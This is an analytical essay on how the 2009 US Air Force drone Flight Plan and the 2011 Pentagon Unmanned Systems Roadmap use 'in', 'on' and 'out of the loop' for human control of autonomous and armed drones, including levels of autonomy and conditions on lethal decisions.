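# "On the Loop" in US Military Unmanned Systems Roadmaps, 2009–2011

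## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

A person is "on the loop" when a machine acts by itself while that person watches it and can step in. The phrase appears in the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009; "the Flight Plan"), a long-range plan for drones in which the Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Two years later, the Department of Defense published its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011–2036* ("the 2011 Roadmap"), which foresaw a gradual reduction in human control over all kinds of unmanned systems. Critics of autonomous weapons quoted the few relevant sentences as evidence that the military intended to remove humans from decisions to use force. Another reading is that the planners were describing people who supervise automated tasks, and left the authority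 to kill to later policy. Much of the disagreement depends on what a loop is and which loop the writers meant.

A military roadmap is a plan for the equipment, technology, training and policy that a service or department expects to want over several years, and roughly in what order. The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), an earlier edition of the 2011 Roadmap, includes a vision chapter, a list of goals, and data sheets on individual vehicles and technologies, among them a mine-clearing robot and an "intelligent mobile grenade".

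### Two different loops

In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with the desired value, and a mechanism makes a correction, after which the sensor measures again. A thermostat does this without a person. When a driver holds a car at a steady speed by eye and foot, she is part of the loop, and it stops without her. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty sorted control systems into only two groups, those with a human in the loop and those without.

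Military writers often use "the loop" to mean the OODA loop. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, devised it to explain why American pilots had got the better of Soviet jets in the Korean War. In this cycle, a pilot observes, orients himself (makes sense of what he has observed), decides and acts, then begins again. According to Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, the advantage goes to the pilot who decides faster and more accurately and disrupts his opponent's cycle.

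Engineers applied the model to machines. *An Integrated Command and Control Architecture Concept for Unmanned Systems* (Buckley, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) describes a command system that Naval Postgraduate School students designed for the unmanned forces of 2030. The students based the system's command principles on Boyd's loop, and concluded from their modelling that defence against high-speed missiles required autonomous aircraft. That conclusion suggests why it matters which loop is meant. An autopilot's control loop only has to be quick enough to keep the aircraft steady, but a decision cycle in combat has to be faster than the opponent's, and any person who takes part slows it down.

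Marra and McNeil hold that when commentators argue over who is in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about." They are right about the Flight Plan, where the Air Force used the phrase in a paragraph about the OODA loop, but their claim is too confident as a general rule. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, including steering, but on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance, though nothing in the car has changed. DiNapoli also cites a defence official, Joseph Chapa, who argued that one could call the same imaginary drone swarm in-the-loop, on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, contains the same complaint, that many people who use this language never specify the loop. DiNapoli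 wants the Pentagon to stop using these terms.

Even when "the loop" means the OODA loop, the human's role in it can vary. Marra and McNeil match its steps to a four-stage model by the engineer Thomas Sheridan: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Software can do the first two stages and leave the third to a person, or it can do all four while a person watches. Both arrangements shorten the cycle, but the software makes the decision only in the second.

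### One strike, told three ways

Suppose an armed drone is circling above a road. A pickup truck comes into view, and the drone's software matches it to a description of trucks that carry enemy fighters.

In the first version, the operator is in the loop. The software marks the truck on her screen, aims the laser and waits. The missile launches only if she gives the command. If she has doubts, or the satellite link fails, it does not launch.

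In the second version the screen shows the same truck and a countdown of twenty seconds. The operator can cancel the attack. If she does nothing, the missile leaves. She is on the loop, and her silence now has the effect of consent. (Designers could make the drone hold its fire whenever the link fails, but they would have to build that in.)

In the third case, a commander sends the drone to the road with a description of the trucks it should hit, and it finds one and destroys it with nobody watching. The commander chose the place and the type of target, but no human approved the strike on that particular truck or had a chance to stop it. People disagree about how much the commander's involvement counts. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

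DiNapoli takes his own definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, and they follow the same lines. A human is in the loop if the weapon fires only on a human command, on the loop if an operator can override the weapon, and out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input or interaction. The last definition also needs to account for delay. If an operator watches the third strike on a screen, but the picture reaches her after the missile has been launched, she is monitoring the drone but cannot intervene. It makes sense to count her as out of the loop too.

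Engineers call the first two arrangements management by consent, where a human must approve the computer's proposal, and management by exception, where the computer goes ahead unless a human vetoes it (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*). The labels fit modes of operation better than they fit weapons. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017) lists the Patriot air defence missile as an in-the-loop system because it needs an operator's confirmation before it engages. Cummings and colleagues, however, describe Patriot crews in Iraq who had about fifteen seconds to veto the computer's solution, which is an on-the-loop arrangement. Presumably each description is true of some setting of the system. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, is more precise about the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, and calls it on-the-loop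 when it operates in autonomous mode.

### A person can be on one loop and in another

A drone mission involves several jobs that designers can automate separately. Cummings and colleagues draw them as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and the avoidance of threats and no-fly zones. The outermost is mission and payload management, which requires someone to watch the sensors and exercise judgement. A further loop, which the operator attends to only occasionally, monitors the health of the system. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, because a stalled aircraft cannot complete its mission. Flying by hand also takes attention that the operator needs for the outer loops. Cummings and colleagues blame a number of Predator crashes on operators who were overloaded or attended to the wrong loop. To let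 one person control several aircraft, they recommend automating the innermost loop first and working outwards.

*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a test system that divides the work differently, with separate levels of autonomy for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. Five functions are enough to show the difference for an air strike.

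| Function | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Works the stick and throttle | Watches the autopilot and can take over |
| Navigating | Chooses each change of course | Watches the aircraft choose its route and can change it |
| Searching | Points the camera | Watches the software scan an area and can redirect it |
| Identifying a target | Judges from the imagery what the object is | Sees the software's identification and can reject it |
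| Releasing a weapon | Gives the command to fire | Can cancel a launch that will otherwise go ahead |

A crew can be on the loop for one function and in the loop for another at the same time. The pilot may only watch while the autopilot holds the aircraft in its orbit, but an operator may still have to move the camera by hand and command the missile to launch. In that case, "the human is on the loop" applies to flying the aircraft but not to firing the missile.

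The last two rows are harder to separate than the table suggests. An operator who gives the command to fire at a truck that software has identified is in the loop for the weapon release but at best on the loop for the identification. If she has good imagery and time to study it, her command is a judgement about the truck. If she has only the software's label, she is deciding whether to trust the software, and her place in the loop is much less valuable.

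### How crews flew the Predator and Reaper in 2009

The Air Force's armed drones in 2009 were the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. A Predator needed a crew of two on the ground, a pilot and a sensor operator. The Air Force had added a mission intelligence coordinator to Predator and Reaper operations because crews had more and more information to put together. Within about 100 miles of the runway, a crew could fly the aircraft by direct radio link. Beyond that, a crew controlled it by satellite and could be on another continent, an arrangement the Air Force called remote split operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) reported that these links ran over commercial, unencrypted channels that an outsider could potentially intercept.

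The U.S. Air Force Flight Plan says that pilots flew both types manually, by "semi-autonomous monitored flight" or by pre-programmed flight. So the pilot was in the loop for flying during some parts of a mission and on the loop during others, years before anyone could have called the aircraft an autonomous weapon. Even in 2013, Marra and McNeil wrote that humans generally decided when to launch a drone, where it should fly and whether it should act against a suspect. They described most of the drones then in service as souped-up, remote-controlled airplanes.

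Firing was also a very small part of the work. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who ran Air Force intelligence and surveillance, told the magazine that two F-16s took six minutes to deliver the bombs that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the al Qaeda leader in Iraq, but that finding and tracking him took 6,000 hours of Predator time. A planner who wanted to save labour would look at those 6,000 hours first, and could automate much of that work without automating the decision to attack.

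### Supervisors before "on the loop"

The role, which engineers call supervisory control, is much older than the Flight Plan. Sheridan did much to establish it as a subject. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface could control underwater vehicles and their manipulators with varying degrees of automation, including by supervising semiautonomous systems. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter for the National Research Council, found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients. Cummings and colleagues follow Sheridan in defining the role as an operator who interacts intermittently with a computer, receiving feedback from a process and sending commands to it. They wrote in 2007 that, by this definition,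 every unmanned aircraft in the Pentagon's inventory already operated under some level of supervisory control.

This gives the planners' reading some support, since engineers in 2009 were familiar with the idea of a human supervisor. But "supervisory control" is a broader term than "on the loop". A supervisor may have to approve every step, as in management by consent, and Cummings and colleagues describe such an operator as "in the loop". Translating "on the loop" as "supervisory control" therefore leaves it unclear whether the machine must wait for approval.

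In the years before the Flight Plan, work on unmanned combat aircraft applied the idea to aircraft that would carry weapons. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine said that one operator would control many of these aircraft at once, and that "manage" was the preferred word. One interviewee had simulated a single person controlling up to six. The aircraft would fly themselves to the target and back, but the operator would be more closely involved in releasing weapons. Colonel Earl Wyatt, who managed the combat drone programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the operator as the "battle manager" of several aircraft. His description appeared in an article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications, before one of the programme's aircraft had begun the flight tests planned for 2004.

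The closest match to the later phrase comes from the successor programme, J-UCAS, which began in 2003. Space War's *Mixing Manned And Unmanned Carrier-Based Flight Operations* reported on a trial of landing procedures for aircraft carriers, in which the drone's operator normally monitored the exchange between the carrier's system and the aircraft rather than taking part in the air traffic control loop. The operator was on the loop in the later sense, although the article did not use the phrase and the loop concerned traffic around a ship. Other writers used "in the loop" broadly enough to include supervisors. Reising and Taylor, introducing a task group's study of uninhabited military vehicles, wrote that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion".

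The Flight Plan of May 2009 is the earliest text found so far that puts a human "on the loop", but the search was short, and an older briefing or article may well exist. The Air Force put both "in the loop" and "on the loop" in quotation marks, which it might have done whether its planners had just coined the second phrase or had heard it in meetings for years.

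## What the Air Force Flight Plan of 2009 says about human control

The passage about humans "on the loop" takes up less than one page of the 82-page Flight Plan. Most of the rest covers airframes, satellite links, pilot training, maintenance and budgets. Two annexes, on threats and on gaps in the Air Force's capabilities, are classified.

The Air Force's Unmanned Aircraft Systems Task Force, directed by Colonel Eric Mathewson, developed the plan. The plan's cover is dated 18 May 2009. According to the U.S. Air Force's press release *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), Air Force Secretary Michael Donley and Chief of Staff General Norton Schwartz approved it on 23 June. Both men signed the one-page executive summary, which does not mention the loop or lethal decisions but lists "autonomous-capable operations" among the features of the planned aircraft.

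The Air Force launched the plan publicly at the Pentagon on 23 July. General William Fraser, the vice chief of staff, called it a template for the Air Force of 2047, the service's centenary year. Mathewson was more cautious, offering "concepts and possibilities that will fill in and morph over time", according to Gilmore's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, a report for the military's own press service. In the plan's introduction, however, the Air Force called it "an actionable plan" and promised to carry out its actions. That description fits Annex 5, which lists immediate tasks, most with a deadline and a responsible office, though many depended on funding. The loop passage is in Annex 4, which is closer to Mathewson's description because it sets out how drones might evolve over four decades.

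### From the OODA loop to the perceive-act line

"On the loop" first appears near the front of the plan, in a list of ten assumptions that guided the rest. The sixth, which does not concern weapons, is that agile, redundant and robust command and control makes possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of drones. The Flight Plan thus equates the phrase with "supervisory control", an older engineering term, and makes the supervisor's role depend on good communications.

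The Flight Plan's ninth assumption is that the "range, reach, and lethality" of combat in 2047 will require networks of unmanned systems that can provide "perceive-act line execution". The Flight Plan explains the term two pages later, in a passage on how drones might compress Boyd's OODA loop. A drone that could perceive a situation and act independently, "with limited or little human input", would greatly shorten decision time. The term leaves out the loop's two middle steps, orienting and deciding. Software would still have to identify an object and choose a response, but quickly enough for perception to lead almost directly to action.

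The Flight Plan justified this by pointing to competition, calling the perceive-act line "critical" to countering opponents who also wanted to automate their drones. This is a reasonable extension of Boyd's argument about speed, but it is hard to judge how far it applied to the threats of 2009 because the Flight Plan referred readers to a classified annex for the details. The Flight Plan also assumed, without argument, that combat in 2047 would require such speed.

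*Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), the launch presentation, a set of slides for Deptula and Mathewson, includes the assumption about the "man on the loop" but omits the one about lethality and the perceive-act line. The slides also omit two assumptions about industry and budgets, so a lack of space may be the only reason.

### The paragraph on page 41

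Section 4.6, "Path to Autonomy", is the part that critics later quoted. The Flight Plan began this section by observing that technology had mostly supported people but was now starting to participate fully "with humans in each step" of the OODA loop. It predicted that in 2047 technology would be able to cut the time needed to complete the loop to "micro or nano-seconds".

Taken literally, the figure is impossible for most of what a combat aircraft does. A radar pulse needs about 200 microseconds to reach a target 30 kilometres away and return, and a missile needs many seconds to cover the same distance. The figure makes sense only for the computing, which roughly means orienting and deciding. A person would exercise judgement in those steps, but could not take part in one that lasts a microsecond.

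The Flight Plan then compares drones to a chess master who outperforms merely proficient players, presumably because the master sees a good move at a glance. It says that drones could react at the new speeds, and so the loop would move towards becoming a "perceive and act" vector, a slightly different name for the perceive-act line.

The 2009 Flight Plan states, "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", and describes the new role as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

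The Flight Plan did not define "certain decisions", a phrase that would cover both choosing a new route around a storm and choosing to fire a missile. The examples elsewhere in Annex 4 are mostly mild. Planners expected taxiing, ground refuelling and pallet loading for a future large transport drone to proceed "with only human monitoring of autonomous actions". In the near-term swarm concept, a single operator would monitor a group of partially autonomous drones that flew to an area, avoided one another, detected possible targets and worked out which aircraft should answer each request for imagery. The drones would make many decisions automatically, but the description does not include a decision to engage a target.

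The Flight Plan also leaves unclear whether the person is monitoring the execution of human or machine decisions. If a commander decides to destroy a bridge and a drone carries out the attack, the person watching the drone is monitoring the execution of a human decision, which is nothing new. If the drone's software picks the bridge, she is monitoring the execution of the machine's decision, and her role is very different. The Flight Plan probably refers to machine decisions, because the paragraph is about machines that shorten the decision cycle, but its wording covers both.

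The word "certain" implies that there are other decisions, and the Flight Plan does not explain how those would be handled. People might continue to make them, but the wording equally allows for some decisions that nobody would monitor, such as the thousands of small corrections that keep an aircraft level. The sentence also doesn't mention any power to intervene. The Flight Plan adds that power two paragraphs later, and without it a person "on the loop" could only watch.

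### Whether the AI sentence belongs with it

The Flight Plan ends the paragraph by predicting that advances in AI will simultaneously enable systems to make combat decisions and act on them "within legal and policy constraints without necessarily requiring human input".

A reader can treat the Flight Plan's sentence about AI as separate from its sentence about monitoring. On that reading, the Flight Plan describes two parallel trends. People would supervise more of the routine work, while computers would become capable of making combat decisions, whether or not that capability was used. "On the loop" would then have no particular connection with killing. This reading is less reassuring than it may seem, because the AI sentence mentions no human supervisor. Read on its own, it describes combat decisions that nobody would have to monitor.

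If the sentences belong together, the person on the loop supervises the combat decisions. That reading restores a human role during an attack, but it also extends "on the loop" to weapons, with the machine deciding whether to engage.

The word "simultaneously" tells us only that the two developments would happen at the same time. The Flight Plan opens its next paragraph with the question of authorising "lethal combat decisions", so the combat decisions it discusses clearly include killing. The paragraph after that covers what should happen if leaders allow some autonomy, and it reuses an earlier phrase, with humans "monitoring the execution of operations". The repetition is good evidence that the planners imagined the same supervisor in both cases. Reading the two sentences together therefore gives the better account of what they wanted if machines received lethal authority, though it doesn't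 show that they expected machines to receive it.

### The conditions on lethal decisions

Lethal authority, in the planners' words, was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". They named four such questions:

- whether it was appropriate for machines to have this ability at all;
- in what circumstances commanders should use it;
- who would be responsible for mistakes;
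- what limits the systems' autonomy should have.

Leaders could have resolved the first of these questions by deciding against such weapons. The Flight Plan does not discuss that outcome here, and goes straight to what should happen "assuming the decision is reached to allow some degree of autonomy".

A caveat about nuclear weapons comes between the two. The sentence is badly written, but it seems to mean that an unmanned nuclear strike might become technically feasible before anyone had developed the safeguards for it. The Flight Plan calls for the headquarters staff known as A10 to work out what role drones should have in the nuclear forces and to take its proposals to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. Nuclear strike is the only mission in section 4.6 that the plan singles out for special caution.

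The Flight Plan also says that ethical discussions and policy decisions "must take place in the near term", so that they can guide the technology before it develops on a path of its own. The policy items in its list of immediate actions cover access to civilian airspace, logistics support, career paths and approval of the plan itself, but not this debate. In the charts for the plan's four phases, "Autonomy" appears as a policy step only in the last phase, which covers 2025 to 2047. That entry could mark the date when a policy would take effect, long after the debate had ended. Even so, the plan assigns an office and a deadline to an airship demonstration and assigns neither to the ethical debate.

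If leaders permitted some autonomy, commanders would still set its level by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission, "just as they set rules of engagement" for their personnel. A drone might, for example, choose its own route to an area and then wait for a human decision before attacking. The comparison with rules of engagement is inexact, because a pilot who is told when she may fire still has to judge whether the situation meets the rules, while a commander who raises a drone's level of autonomy hands that judgement to software.

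The Flight Plan states its safeguards in one sentence. The systems' programming would follow human intent, and the people monitoring an operation would keep the ability to override the system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously during the mission". An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine later cited the Flight Plan to support the view that humans remain in control, and this sentence is the best basis for that reading. However, the Flight Plan does not explain how to meet this requirement, including what an operator would see, how much warning she would get, or how her command could take effect in time to change a decision made in microseconds.

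The Flight Plan acknowledged elsewhere that any override would depend on satellite links that might be jammed, overloaded or broken, and that there was "never a 100 percent guarantee" that a message would reach the other end. Warfighters needed near-immediate access to satellites to exercise "positive command and control". The planners hoped to secure that access with back-up routes and protected military satellites. Section 4.6 contains no instruction for what an autonomous drone should do when it can no longer receive its supervisor's signals.

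### Human input as a matter of policy

An earlier passage, in the main body of the plan, discusses the same subject in calmer language. It states that faster computers would enable systems to "make some decisions and potentially act on them" without human input, and that policy, law, doctrine and operating concepts would determine how much input "specific aspects of missions" required. The U.S. Air Force planners evidently meant to decide the human's role separately for each function.

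This passage is the Flight Plan's clearest statement that technical progress alone would not decide how much control people have. But the plan does not reserve any function for people, and "the level of human input required" for a strike could in principle be zero.

The Flight Plan's most far-reaching statement about human control comes at the end of several pages about bandwidth. Because an adversary might block the data links, the plan says the Air Force should keep combining manned and unmanned aircraft, including some that could fly with or without a crew. The Air Force could then still threaten strategic targets if it lacked secure links or "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

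The reasoning seems to be that once the links were gone, either a drone would attack by itself or a crewed aircraft would have to go. A drone that has lost its link has no supervisor, so an autonomous strike would leave humans out of the loop even if engineers had built in an override. This is stronger evidence that the Air Force was contemplating attacks without human supervision than the sentence about being on the loop. But the planners also treated a political refusal to allow such attacks as a real possibility, and they wanted crewed aircraft to fall back on.

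### Four phases to 2047

The Flight Plan sets out the path to autonomy in four phases, dated by U.S. fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year. The U.S. Air Force press release mentions only three phases (near, mid and far), probably because the Flight Plan labels both of the last two "long term".

| Period | Main aim | Steps that affect the human's role |
|---|---|---|
| FY2009–10, near term | More efficient operations | One pilot controls several aircraft on basic missions "with man in the loop"; the Reaper demonstrates automatic take-off and landing |
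| FY2010–15, mid-term | Faster innovation | Standard interfaces and interchangeable payloads allow developers to add autonomy in stages |
| FY2015–25, long term | Full integration with other aircraft | Drones avoid collisions by themselves, fly in formation and cooperate in engaging targets; software processes more of the imagery |
| FY2025–47, long term | "Path Toward Full Autonomy" | Automatic target engagement, swarming, automatic refuelling in the air, hypersonic flight |

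For the near term, the Flight Plan still uses "in the loop", even for a pilot managing several aircraft. The mid-term phase is mostly about procurement. Manufacturers owned the designs of their systems and could not easily change the software while meeting the terms of their contracts, which the planners thought held autonomy back. The planners wanted to define common standards so that companies would compete over components, and they expected the later phases to depend on this.

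The Flight Plan describes three successive versions of a medium-sized successor to the Reaper. The first, which the Air Force hoped to have by 2020, would take off, land and eventually fly to its station automatically. Operators would direct it on the way but would not have to control it until it arrived to carry out the mission. In the second version, several aircraft would cooperate on "lethal and non-lethal missions at the command of a single pilot". The third would add strategic attack, missile defence and combat against other aircraft. The Flight Plan does not specify at which stage, if any, the pilot would stop approving individual shots.

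The same gap appears in the planners' idea of a "loyal wingman", a drone that would accompany a crewed aircraft, because they left open who would fire. The drone would attack air defences and carry extra weapons for "the shooter", a phrase that suggests a person in the crewed aircraft. However, when Isherwood summarised the plan in *Roadmap for Robotics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2009), he listed the use of weapons among the wingman's autonomous tasks.

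### What "full autonomy" meant

The Flight Plan distinguishes automation from full autonomy by how the software makes decisions, not by whether a human is watching, although the title of the last phase sounds like the removal of people. An automated aircraft follows preprogrammed decision logic. It may change course to avoid weather or traffic, but only by rules written in advance. A fully autonomous aircraft is not confined to such rules. It could still have a human on the loop, while a simple automatic weapon could operate without one.

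The Flight Plan lists "automatic target engagement" in its description of the last phase, alongside refuelling, maintenance, hypersonic flight and swarming, but does not define it. The chart in Deptula's slides includes "Auto Tgt Engage", "Autonomous Fight" and "Command of Autonomy", also without explanation. "Automatic target engagement" might cover a drone that shoots down an incoming missile in self-defence, or one that searches for people to attack. Most of the legal and ethical questions in section 4.6 would have different answers in the two cases.

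The Flight Plan explained why it considered existing targeting software inadequate. The software usually compared sensor data with templates of the expected target, which took longer when there were more kinds of target or more varied surroundings. Many of the algorithms were also built around military equipment, and the Flight Plan expected enemies to find ways to defeat the algorithms. Future systems would therefore have to learn. The Flight Plan repeated here that AI would make and execute complex decisions only if law and policy allowed, and that humans would keep the ability to change the level of autonomy.

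Even with those conditions, the planners predicted "a revolution in the roles of humans in air warfare". Fewer operators would fly individual aircraft, and a relatively small number of mission directors would direct swarms. Spending on personnel would move from operations, maintenance and training to design and development. Some of the skills needed for combat would also shift to software development, and design teams would have to plan for different tactics and "levels of response" long before any particular battle.

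Much of the human control in such a force would come from decisions that programmers made in advance. This is consistent with the promise in section 4.6 that programming would follow human intent. It is less consistent with the plan for drones in the final phase to be able to learn new tactics from the experience of others in the swarm. Programmers could intend for the drones to learn without knowing which tactics they would learn, and the Flight Plan does not propose that anyone approve a new tactic before the swarm uses it.

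## What the Pentagon roadmap of 2011 and its companions say about human control

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) sets out the Pentagon's vision for its unmanned forces in two sentences on page 3. The Pentagon hoped to combine many kinds of unmanned system and exploit their advantages, such as endurance, speed and lower risk to human life. It also envisioned these systems working alongside manned ones while "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required" for the unmanned part of the force.

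The planners did not say which decisions they meant, how far the reduction would go or whether it had a limit. They also left the word "required" ambiguous. It can refer to how much help a machine needs, as when good cruise control leaves a driver with less to do but still lets her control the speed herself. It can also refer to what a rule demands, as when the law obliges her to keep her hands on the wheel. The planners could therefore have meant that they wanted machines that need less help, or that they wanted to relax the rules about what people must decide.

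The reasons for autonomy in the 2011 roadmap's executive summary favour the first sense. The roadmap lists autonomy as one of seven challenges, alongside others such as training and propulsion. It calls for more autonomy to reduce the number of people needed, to depend less on full-time high-speed communications, and to shorten the "decision loop cycle time". The first two reasons apply to any drone, including one that carries only a camera. The third has more to do with combat and resembles the Air Force's earlier argument about speed in the Flight Plan. The roadmap adds that anyone introducing autonomy should consider policy and public opinion as well as cost.

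The vision is also about the unmanned force as a whole. The services could fulfill it by replacing hand-flown drones with drones that fly themselves, while still having a human fire every weapon, or by automating the firing.

### Less human control as a testing problem

The sentence appears again on page 14, in a discussion of cost overruns and late programmes. There the Department of Defense called the reduction in human control a "goal" and concluded that autonomous functions would gradually increase and that testers would need new ways to test them.

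Testers of a remotely flown aircraft mainly need to know whether it does what the operator tells it to do, but if the aircraft makes its own decisions, they need to know what it will decide, including in situations nobody thought to test. The planners made this harder by wanting systems that could learn during operations, since programmers could not foresee every contingency. The systems would have to adapt quickly enough to be useful within the adversary's decision loop, and pass what they learned to other machines. The planners admitted that this flexibility would make the systems less predictable, and that commanders needed predictability to trust them.

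They warned that an algorithm that is very good at the problems it was programmed to solve may "fail, and fail badly" at others, because it cannot reconsider a new situation in the light of what the commander wants. They proposed that "red teams" try to provoke bad behaviour before the systems reached the battlefield, and called for "safeties and safeguards" without describing them. They also conceded that no checking process could guarantee that a complex system would be free of errors. These warnings seem at odds with a plan to let machines decide whom to kill, but the planners may have set that goal before they knew how to reach it safely.

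One of the roadmap's three fictional scenarios concerns testing. A military team has 18 months to field a new unmanned system, whose software will take over some support functions limited by slow human reactions or communication problems. The tests are meant to validate autonomy for "nonlethal support functions". The roadmap does not explain the word "nonlethal", but its use suggests that the planners saw weapons as a separate case.

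### Monitoring without the phrase "on the loop"

The phrase "on the loop" appears in the Air Force's Flight Plan but not in the Pentagon's department-wide 2011 Roadmap. The Roadmap mostly uses "loop" for a cycle of decisions, friendly or enemy, and once describes a human who might "enter the loop" of a fully autonomous system. Anyone who quotes the two documents together should keep their wording separate.

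The idea still appears in a scenario set in the 2030s. A nuclear submarine, apparently from an invented rogue state, breaks up off Alaska, and the radiation closes the oil port of Valdez. Ground robots decontaminate the oil terminal around the clock, with human operators "solely in a monitoring function". Like the Flight Plan's best-known sentence, the scenario has people monitoring but doesn't mention a power to intervene, although someone could presumably stop a robot that was digging in the wrong place. Few people would object to this arrangement, since the alternative would be to expose workers to the radiation.

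In the same story, an underwater drone tracks the submarine by itself, but people make the larger decisions, such as whether the information is worth losing the drone. Before the accident, the drone attaches itself to the submarine by a tether and reports its position every three hours. Its operators must choose between moving a relay aircraft to keep receiving the reports, detaching the drone while it still has enough power to get home, and leaving it attached until the battery runs out. They move the aircraft first and sacrifice the drone later, when the submarine heads towards Hawaii.

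### The four levels of autonomy

The 2011 roadmap distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones much as the Air Force had. It then describes four levels of autonomy and calls this description the most commonly referenced of its kind. To compare the levels, suppose the Air Force sends an armed drone over a desert valley where an enemy is hiding mobile missile launchers.

| Level | Definition in the 2011 Roadmap, paraphrased | The drone over the valley |
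|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A human makes all the decisions. The system may respond to sensor data only by providing information. | The operator flies the drone, finds a launcher on her screen and fires at it. |
| 2. Human delegated | The vehicle performs functions by itself when a human has delegated them. Low-level automation, such as engine control, runs only when a human switches it on, and not while she is doing the job herself. | The operator switches on the autopilot, which holds the drone in its orbit while she searches. She still fires the missile. |
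| 3. Human supervised | Once a human has given it permission or direction, the system can start actions in response to what it senses, but only within its current tasks. The human can start actions too. | The operator tells the drone to attack launchers in the valley. It finds one and begins an attack while she watches. |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Humans set goals. The system turns them into tasks and performs them without human interaction. | A commander tells the drone to prevent missile launches from the valley. It works out that it should hunt for launchers, chooses one and attacks. |

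Level 3 is the closest to "on the loop." Its name implies a supervisor, but its definition mentions neither the power to cancel an action nor the time needed to do so. A drone could meet the definition whether it gave the operator a minute or half a second to stop an attack.

Even at level 4, the 2011 roadmap allows a person to step in or give the system new goals in an emergency, though perhaps only after "significant time delays". How useful this is depends on how quickly the system acts. A ship that spends a month tracking a submarine can wait an hour for new instructions. But if the drone over the valley launches its missile twenty seconds after it finds a target, and the commander's message takes a minute to arrive, the message comes too late to prevent the launch. The commander is out of the loop for that attack, even if he can still influence the next one.

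The table has no clear place for management by consent, where software chooses an action and waits for a person to approve it. If the software only labels a launcher on the screen, the drone might still count as level 1, because the system is just providing information. This matters because the planners wanted much more software of that kind. They saw "huge opportunities" for reducing human involvement in processing intelligence, and proposed automatic target recognition to point out possible threats, face recognition to find individuals in video, and software to pick out particular voices. An operator who fires at a man because software has matched his face still makes the decision, but she relies on the match to make it.

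The planners described each level as if it applied to a whole machine, but elsewhere they referred to level 1 "for engagement decisions", which implies that a crew can use different levels for different functions.

The planners also wanted the level of autonomy to change during a mission. It "should dynamically adjust" according to the operator's workload and what the system perceives her intent to be. The Flight Plan would let the people monitoring an operation change the level. Here the system could apparently change it too, and might take on more of the work when the operator was busiest. That would help someone navigating six unarmed aircraft, but if the arrangement covered weapons, the operator would be least involved in an attack when she had the least attention to spare. The planners did not say whether they would exclude weapons.

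### The paragraph that appears twice

The planners' clearest statement about lethal force appears on page 17 and again, nearly word for word, on page 50. The Department of Defense made three points in it:

- Armed unmanned systems operated at level 1 for engagement decisions. A human decided both to use force and which specific target to attack.
- The United States also had defensive systems for manned ships and installations, with human-supervised modes at level 3, and had operated them for decades.
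- In unmanned systems, humans would keep control over whether to use force, and over which individual targets to attack with lethal force, "for the foreseeable future".

This goes further than anything in the Flight Plan, which did not reserve any function for people. Because the third point refers to individual targets, it seems to rule out the level 4 drone in the table. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any launcher it finds has chosen only a type of target. On a strict reading, the third point also rules out an attack by a drone that has lost contact with its operators. Elsewhere the planners listed as a benefit of autonomy that machines could operate in caves, under water or through enemy jamming, where human control would be very limited. This is compatible with the third point if the machines do not attack anything there.

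However, the wording becomes looser from the first point to the third. In the first, a human *made* the decisions in 2011, while in the third, future decisions would remain under human *control*. A more natural reading of the third point is that the planners expected the existing practice to continue, because the sentence follows directly from their description of that practice and uses the word "retained". But a supervisor who can veto a machine's choice has some control over it, so a defender of level 3 weapons could argue that they satisfied the third point.

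The roadmap also gives no end date for the "foreseeable future." It covers 25 years, so the phrase might mean the whole period to 2036, or only the few years for which officials could predict policy with any confidence.

The two copies of the paragraph appear in different contexts. On page 17 it follows a list of jobs that the planners expected armed machines to take on, including air-to-air combat and, for ground vehicles, assault operations. That copy begins with a reminder that military personnel must obey the law of war when they use "autonomous or unmanned weapon systems". On page 50 the planners introduced the same points by saying that autonomous systems involving the use of force would especially need policy guidelines. So they expected more weapons on unmanned vehicles and thought autonomous systems that use force needed rules, but they also expected humans to keep the decisions.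 One of the challenges they listed for autonomy was to work out which decisions people could "safely and ethically" delegate, and under what conditions, and they did not exclude decisions to use force.

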